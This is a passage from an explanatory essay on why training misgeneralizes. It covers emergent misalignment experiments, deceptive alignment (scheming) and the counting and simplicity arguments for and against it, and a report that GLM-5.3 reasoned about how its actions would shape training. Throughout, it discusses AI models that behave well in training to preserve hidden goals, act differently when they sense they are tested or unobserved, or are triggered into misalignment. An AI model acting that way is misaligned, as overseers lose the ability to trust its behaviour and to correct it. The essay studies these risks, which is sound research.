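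*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) disputes the persona account. Before any harmful training, Li and colleagues measured how far the model's activations for each of 822 test prompts were from its average activations for the training prompts. After training, the closer prompts drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Distance made no such difference when a system prompt told a model to play an evil character. They also found that the internal "misalignment directions" of models trained on medical and financial advice were similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical), while those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04).

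The correlation of −0.73 overstates how predictable individual answers are, because Li and colleagues averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and used the layer that gave the best result. Zhang and colleagues, using a different method, used activations recorded before the harmful training to explain 20 to 50 percent of the variation between individual questions. Li and colleagues' results are strong evidence against a complete change of character, but they are compatible with a character that appears mainly in contexts resembling the training data.

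### Changing what generalizes

If the bias depends on what a prompt resembles, changing the form of the training data should change how far the fault spreads. Li and colleagues rewrote datasets so that the same content appeared either as advice or as code. The code versions produced 52.5 percent less misalignment on average.

Earlier training matters too. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied the text about AI in their training data. They asked the models to choose between a safe and an unsafe action in thousands of scenarios, such as one where an AI could secretly make its successor loyal to itself. The table shows how often the models chose the unsafe action before any training as assistants.

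| What the model read about AI | Scenarios covered by the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up about 1 percent of the text. After identical training as assistants, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained with the good examples chose the unsafe action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the one trained on ordinary web text. The bad examples had no lasting harmful effect, and after assistant training the model trained with them also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The questions were multiple-choice, so the results are more direct evidence of which answer a model predicts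 an AI assistant would give than of how the model would act.

Mixing harmless conversations into the harmful data rules out the rule "misbehave everywhere", but not "misbehave when the conversation resembles the harmful examples". Dubiński and colleagues found that models often learned something like the second rule. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20 percent were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked what to do when bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned a fishing trip instead. It did as well as the original GPT-4o on a test of factual accuracy, so this was not a general loss of ability.

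They found the same pattern with insecure code. When GPT-4o was trained on a mix of ordinary helpful conversation and up to 90 percent insecure code, it gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. But when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a model trained on 20 percent insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3 percent of the time. Training on 10,000 harmless conversations after the insecure code also left some misalignment that code-like prompts could bring out.

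How quickly such training appears to work can depend on superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), differences in answer length largely explained why a few good examples at first seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

A third remedy is *inoculation prompting*, which adds to the training prompts an instruction that makes the bad behaviour acceptable, for instance by asking for it. Dubiński and colleagues found that this prevented misalignment on ordinary questions, but that including the added instruction triggered the misalignment. Instructions with a similar form could do the same, even when they had the opposite meaning. Training on answers written by the model itself, or on answers that included reasoning, made this less common but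 did not eliminate it.

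## Counting and simplicity arguments about hidden goals

Researchers exposed the CoinRun agent's mistake by moving the coin, and largely corrected it by training on more varied levels. That remedy would fail on a model that had a different goal but collected the coin wherever it lay because it expected training to change its goal otherwise. Hubinger and colleagues called this *deceptive alignment* in 2019, and many researchers now call it *scheming*. Such a model would behave exactly like one with the intended goal during training, so inductive bias determines which of the two training produces.

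### More ways to have the wrong goal

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger (2022) sorts models that behave perfectly in training into three classes. An internally aligned model contains the intended goal itself. A corrigibly aligned model tries to find out what its developers want and then does it. A deceptively aligned model has some other long-term goal and behaves well to get through training with that goal intact.

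He compares them to three people who follow the Bible. Jesus shares God's values, Martin Luther studies the text to obey it, and Blaise Pascal obeys because he fears hell. There is only one way to be Jesus, but several ways to be Luther, because different copies or readings of the Bible would serve equally well. A Pascal can care about anything, so there are far more possible Pascals, and training will probably find one of them.

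Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) contains two versions of the counting argument. In the strict version, a model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, so we should expect training to select a schemer. Carlsmith relies more on a "hazy" version, in which there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming and still earn high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He put the probability that a model would perform well in training substantially as a way of gaining power later at about 25 percent. The estimate applies to a model somewhat better than humans that pursues goals coherently and understands its situation, trained with the standard methods of the time on varied, long, real-world tasks.

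The strict argument needs several premises:

- The model pursues a goal, and that goal could have been different while its knowledge and planning ability stayed the same.
- The model understands that it is in training and that training may change it.
- Its goal concerns what happens after the current training episode.
- Behaving well in training really does serve that goal, which requires the goal to survive training.
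- Among models that perform equally well, training picks a kind of model roughly in proportion to how many there are.

The middle premises are why more varied training doesn't help. In the corridor example, 625 possible goals earned full reward as long as the coin was always on the right. Putting the coin on every square during training rules out all of them except "reach the coin". But it can't rule out a goal that the robot can achieve only after training, if the robot knows that missing the coin would take away that chance. A robot with such a goal will walk to the coin wherever it is.

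### The same count applied to addition

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalize. Their example is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits from 992 solved problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. If a function may give any answer to any problem, 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008 functions fit the training data. Almost all of them get nearly every problem outside the training data wrong. Yet networks trained on this task generalize to new problems.

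This count is the uniform average from the no-free-lunch theorem for learning. Among the functions that fit the 992 problems, each of the 19,999 answers to an unseen problem is equally common. A function picked at random therefore gets about one unseen problem in 20,000 right, which is no better than guessing. The strict counting argument applies the same method to goals. Each goal that fits the training record counts once, and very few of these goals are the intended one.

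The experiments with random labels showed that networks can also represent bad functions. Belrose and Pope cite a more direct demonstration by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who added a term to the loss that rewarded mistakes on data outside the training set. This produced networks that were nearly perfect on the training set and no better than chance on a test set. Ordinary training does not produce such networks, even though some of them had parameters close to those of a normally trained network that scored 98.5 percent on the test set.

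Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour any. Its results depend on how one divides up the outcomes. If the outcomes are "the model schemes" and "the model doesn't scheme", the probability of scheming is 50 percent, but splitting the second outcome in two lowers it to 33 percent. Sterkenburg and Grünwald similarly objected to calling all learners equal "on average" without justifying the weights used in the average.

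The objection defeats the strict argument as it stands, because counting goals equally needs a justification and the corresponding count of functions gives a false prediction. It weakens the hazy version less. *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026) describes the general form as expecting the more numerous kind of outcome "absent any strong reason" to expect the other. We have a strong reason to expect networks not to overfit, because people have tested many of them on new data and found that they generalize. However, a scheming model would also pass any test that it took to be part of training. Success on new addition problems therefore shows that training is biased towards functions that continue the pattern, but it doesn't show whether a model is scheming, since both kinds of model would continue it.

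### Counting programs instead of functions

In comments under the essay, Hubinger replied that he had never meant to count functions. He said one should count the programs or parameter settings that implement them, and that simple functions have many more of these. In his example, some points lie on a straight line. Only one function continues the line, while vast numbers of functions fit the points but leave the line elsewhere. But a short program for the line can be padded with useless instructions in a huge number of ways.

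Suppose, for example, that every program is 1,000 bits long. Computing the line takes 50 bits, and the other 950 can be anything, so 2⁹⁵⁰ programs compute it. Storing the given points in a table takes 300 bits, and the other 700 can determine the answers everywhere else, so 2⁷⁰⁰ programs do this. The programs that compute the line outnumber those that store the table by a factor of 2²⁵⁰. The oatmeal network favoured "never tasty" for a similar reason, because many of its parameters could take any value when it gave that answer.

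This kind of count correctly predicts that networks generalize, so the addition example no longer refutes it. But it may not favour hidden goals. Suppose the intended goal takes 20 bits to describe, 1,000 other long-term goals take 12 bits each, and every program is 100 bits long. A model with one of the other goals also needs some bits for the reasoning that leads from that goal to good behaviour in training. The answer depends on what is counted and on how many bits that reasoning takes:

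| What counts equally | Intended goal | Other goals together | Share with other goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | 1 | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| Programs, if the reasoning takes 20 bits | 2⁸⁰ | 1,000 × 2⁶⁸ | 19.6% |
| Programs, if the reasoning takes 10 bits | 2⁸⁰ | 1,000 × 2⁷⁸ | 99.6% |

In general, the odds in favour of a hidden goal are

q · 2^(g − r),

where g is the length of the intended goal in bits, r is the length of the extra reasoning, and q is the sum of 2⁻ᵏ over the other goals, with k the length of each. In the example, q is 1,000/4,096, or about 0.24, and the two sides are level when the reasoning takes about 18 bits.

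The number of possible goals now matters much less than it seemed to. If each description marks its own end, q can't exceed 1 no matter how many goals there are. Adding a million 40-bit goals would raise q by only about a millionth. The conclusion depends on whether the intended goal takes more bits to specify than the reasoning a schemer needs. Counting goals doesn't show which takes more bits, so the reply saves the method but doesn't establish the conclusion.

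One commenter under Belrose and Pope's essay describes counting and simplicity as two aspects of the same thing. A program that specifies only "the goal is", and then reads whatever random bits come next in memory, is shorter than one that spells out "the goal is helpfulness". This is the case where q is close to 1. Another commenter asks what counting adds once simplicity sets the weights. It adds something, because many goals of equal length have more total weight than one of them, but the formula shows how limited that effect is.

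These are also programs on an imaginary computer, whereas gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a network of fixed size. Hubinger would be happy to count parameter settings directly, but thinks researchers don't understand them well enough to do so. Pakman and colleagues made estimates of this kind for image classifiers with tens of thousands of weights, but "scheming" has no meaning for such classifiers.

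### A short goal or a short route

Hubinger expects g to be larger than r. He imagines a model with knowledge of the world, a planning procedure, and a goal. Any model that does well on hard tasks needs much the same knowledge and planning ability, so only the length of the goal differs. The intended goal gets longer as developers ask for more complicated things, while "gold coins, for as long as possible" stays the same length. If the planning procedure can already infer that good behaviour now leads to more coins later, r is small. For a complicated enough training objective, the schemer should then be simpler than a model with the intended goal.

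But there may be a more direct route to the intended behaviour. A model that understands its developers already contains a description of what they want, and a corrigibly aligned model only needs to point to it. A schemer has to find the same description to act on it. If both use the same pointer, the aligned model is shorter because it doesn't need a separate goal or any reasoning to connect that goal to the description. If a 10-bit pointer replaces the 20-bit intended goal in the last row of the table, the share of hidden goals falls from 99.6 percent to 19.6 percent.

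Hubinger answers that the pointer is hard to get exactly right. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees will usually follow its mother, but sometimes a person. Similarly, a model might point to what a particular person says, or to a number stored in a computer, and lose reward whenever this differs from what its developers want. Gradient descent then has to correct the pointer. A schemer has its own reason to work out what behavior training rewards, and it can do so each time it runs, so its parameters don't have to contain that information.

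This is an advantage if the model reasons well enough to identify what training rewards. But a model that aimed to do what its developers meant could use much the same reasoning to interpret their instructions. It would still need the right aim, and nobody has measured how many bits it takes to specify that aim compared with a schemer's long-term goal.

The order in which a model learns things may matter as well as the length of the final program. Hubinger expects a model to start with rough goals that usually earn reward, such as moving right to reach the coin, and to learn about the world at the same time. Once the model understands training, gradient descent could immediately improve its performance with a small change that makes one of those goals long-term. The model would then behave well for the sake of that goal, and there would be little further pressure to correct the goal. To become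 internally aligned, the model would have to perfect its goal before it understood training. He thinks this is unlikely for complicated goals, but more plausible for a language model that only learns to predict text, since prediction is a simple objective.

That story works only if the small change is available. A rough goal that applies only within an episode might stay that way, or another small change might improve the pointer first. The starting point also isn't arbitrary. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, adding stories of well-behaved AI to the training text greatly reduced how often models chose unsafe actions.

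Belrose and Pope think the known biases of neural networks are evidence against scheming. Deep networks behave partly like collections of shallower ones, which makes long chains of if-then reasoning hard to implement. This argument is weaker for models that write out long reasoning before they act, because each written word gives the network another pass. Deep networks also favour functions whose outputs change little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically when it detects subtle signs that it can escape control. This second argument seems better, although a model that recognizes many signs of being unobserved might not need to react to any single small one.

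Belrose and Pope also apply the simplicity argument to overfitting. A network that overfits could return a constant outside its training set, which looks simpler than adding correctly everywhere, yet networks learn to add. This comparison leaves out the information needed to identify the training problems. Specifying a random set of 992 problems out of 100 million takes about 18,000 bits, and a network that always adds doesn't need that information. A schemer also has to tell training from deployment, but it could do so by general reasoning about its situation, without storing a list. The overfitting comparison therefore doesn't refute the simplicity argument, although Belrose and Pope are right that "simple" is empty if it only means "likely to result from training".

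### Does the model have a replaceable goal?

All these comparisons assume that a model's goal is separate from its planning, and that the same planning could serve any goal. Belrose and Pope reject this. They think a model learns many habits of behaviour that depend on context, and that people are summarizing these habits when they talk about its goal. They quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that a fully replaceable goal is inefficient, because the model has to keep information that would be useful only for goals it doesn't have.

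They also argue that an explicit objective inside a system may explain little of what it does. Suppose a hospital's software uses a language model to generate many surgical plans, scores each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and chooses the plan with the lowest score. As it scores more plans, it will probably find ones that exploit flaws in the scoring, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. There is no particular reason to expect a plan to blackmail the hospital's managers, because the scoring program learned from past plans to tell safe surgery from risky surgery.

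The Sokoban agents partly support this view. They plan routes to targets in new positions, but researchers couldn't give them an entirely different aim in the same way. But people sometimes hide long-term aims from employers or voters for years, and human brains have no obvious goal slot either. Developers also increasingly train models on long tasks that reward flexible planning. A model could therefore become capable of scheming without a neatly separate goal, though in that case the number of goals that would fit into such a slot is weak evidence of how likely this is.

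### The cost of extra reasoning

Hubinger thinks schemers are at a disadvantage only in speed. A schemer first has to work out why it should pursue the intended goal, while a model that has that goal can pursue it directly. The size of this disadvantage depends on how training weighs running time against program length. Levin search penalizes doubling a program's running time as much as adding one bit to its length. A schemer that needs 10 percent more time would therefore incur a penalty of only 0.14 bits, which could hardly change any of the results in the table. A fixed number of layers instead rules out any reasoning that doesn't fit within them.

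Hubinger doesn't expect a preference for fast solutions to prevent scheming, because developers build larger models so that they can do more computation. He also cites a translation experiment in which networks barely large enough to fit their training data did worst on new data, and infers that favouring fast solutions harms generalization. But smaller networks have fewer parameters and also do less computation, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of speed from that of size. He suggests that rewarding short written reasoning might help on easy inputs, where a schemer's extra steps would be wasted, but might not help on hard inputs that need long reasoning anyway.

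He describes the overall difficulty as some number of bits "underwater", but doesn't know how many. At 10 bits, the odds would favour a schemer by about 1,000 to one, and he thinks a fairly modest change to training might reverse them. At 10,000 bits, developers might have to redesign training completely.

Published probabilities also differ widely. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously in future systems at perhaps 0.1 percent or less, and Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* argues that the chance is below 1 percent for AI powerful enough to transform society. These estimates and Carlsmith's 25 percent concern somewhat different systems, but the gap between 25 percent and 0.1 percent is only a little over eight bits in odds. Nobody can currently estimate g or r to within eight bits, so simplicity arguments are no basis for choosing between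 these probabilities.

### Models that reason about their own training

*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) provides evidence on the premise that a model understands how training may change it. While reading transcripts of standard tests at the safety lab Apollo Research, Højmark and Newman noticed that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions would shape future models. For example, it considered that a misaligned action might be reinforced and become more likely later, and took this into account when deciding what to do. Nobody had tried to elicit such reasoning, and the test environments contained no mention of training or future models.

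Højmark and Newman call this *update-aware reasoning*. A schemer would need it to protect its goal, but it is not scheming in itself. In their examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Their best guess is that the habit came from reinforcement learning, where the model learned to reason at length about how to earn reward. If so, ordinary training can produce the reasoning that scheming requires without first producing a hidden goal.

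Current models can therefore produce update-aware reasoning without carefully designed prompts. But these examples give little evidence of how often they do so, because "occasionally" doesn't specify a rate. To estimate how often such reasoning matters, researchers would need to know how many transcripts they had searched and how often the model would have acted differently without it. For example, a model might reason that giving the expected answer would protect its goals from training, but it might have given that answer anyway.

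Tests of finished models may give a misleading rate of hidden goals. OpenAI notes that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment evaluations. A model can also reason without writing its reasoning down. Højmark and Newman want researchers to search transcripts from throughout training, when a model's decision to protect a goal could affect the finished model.
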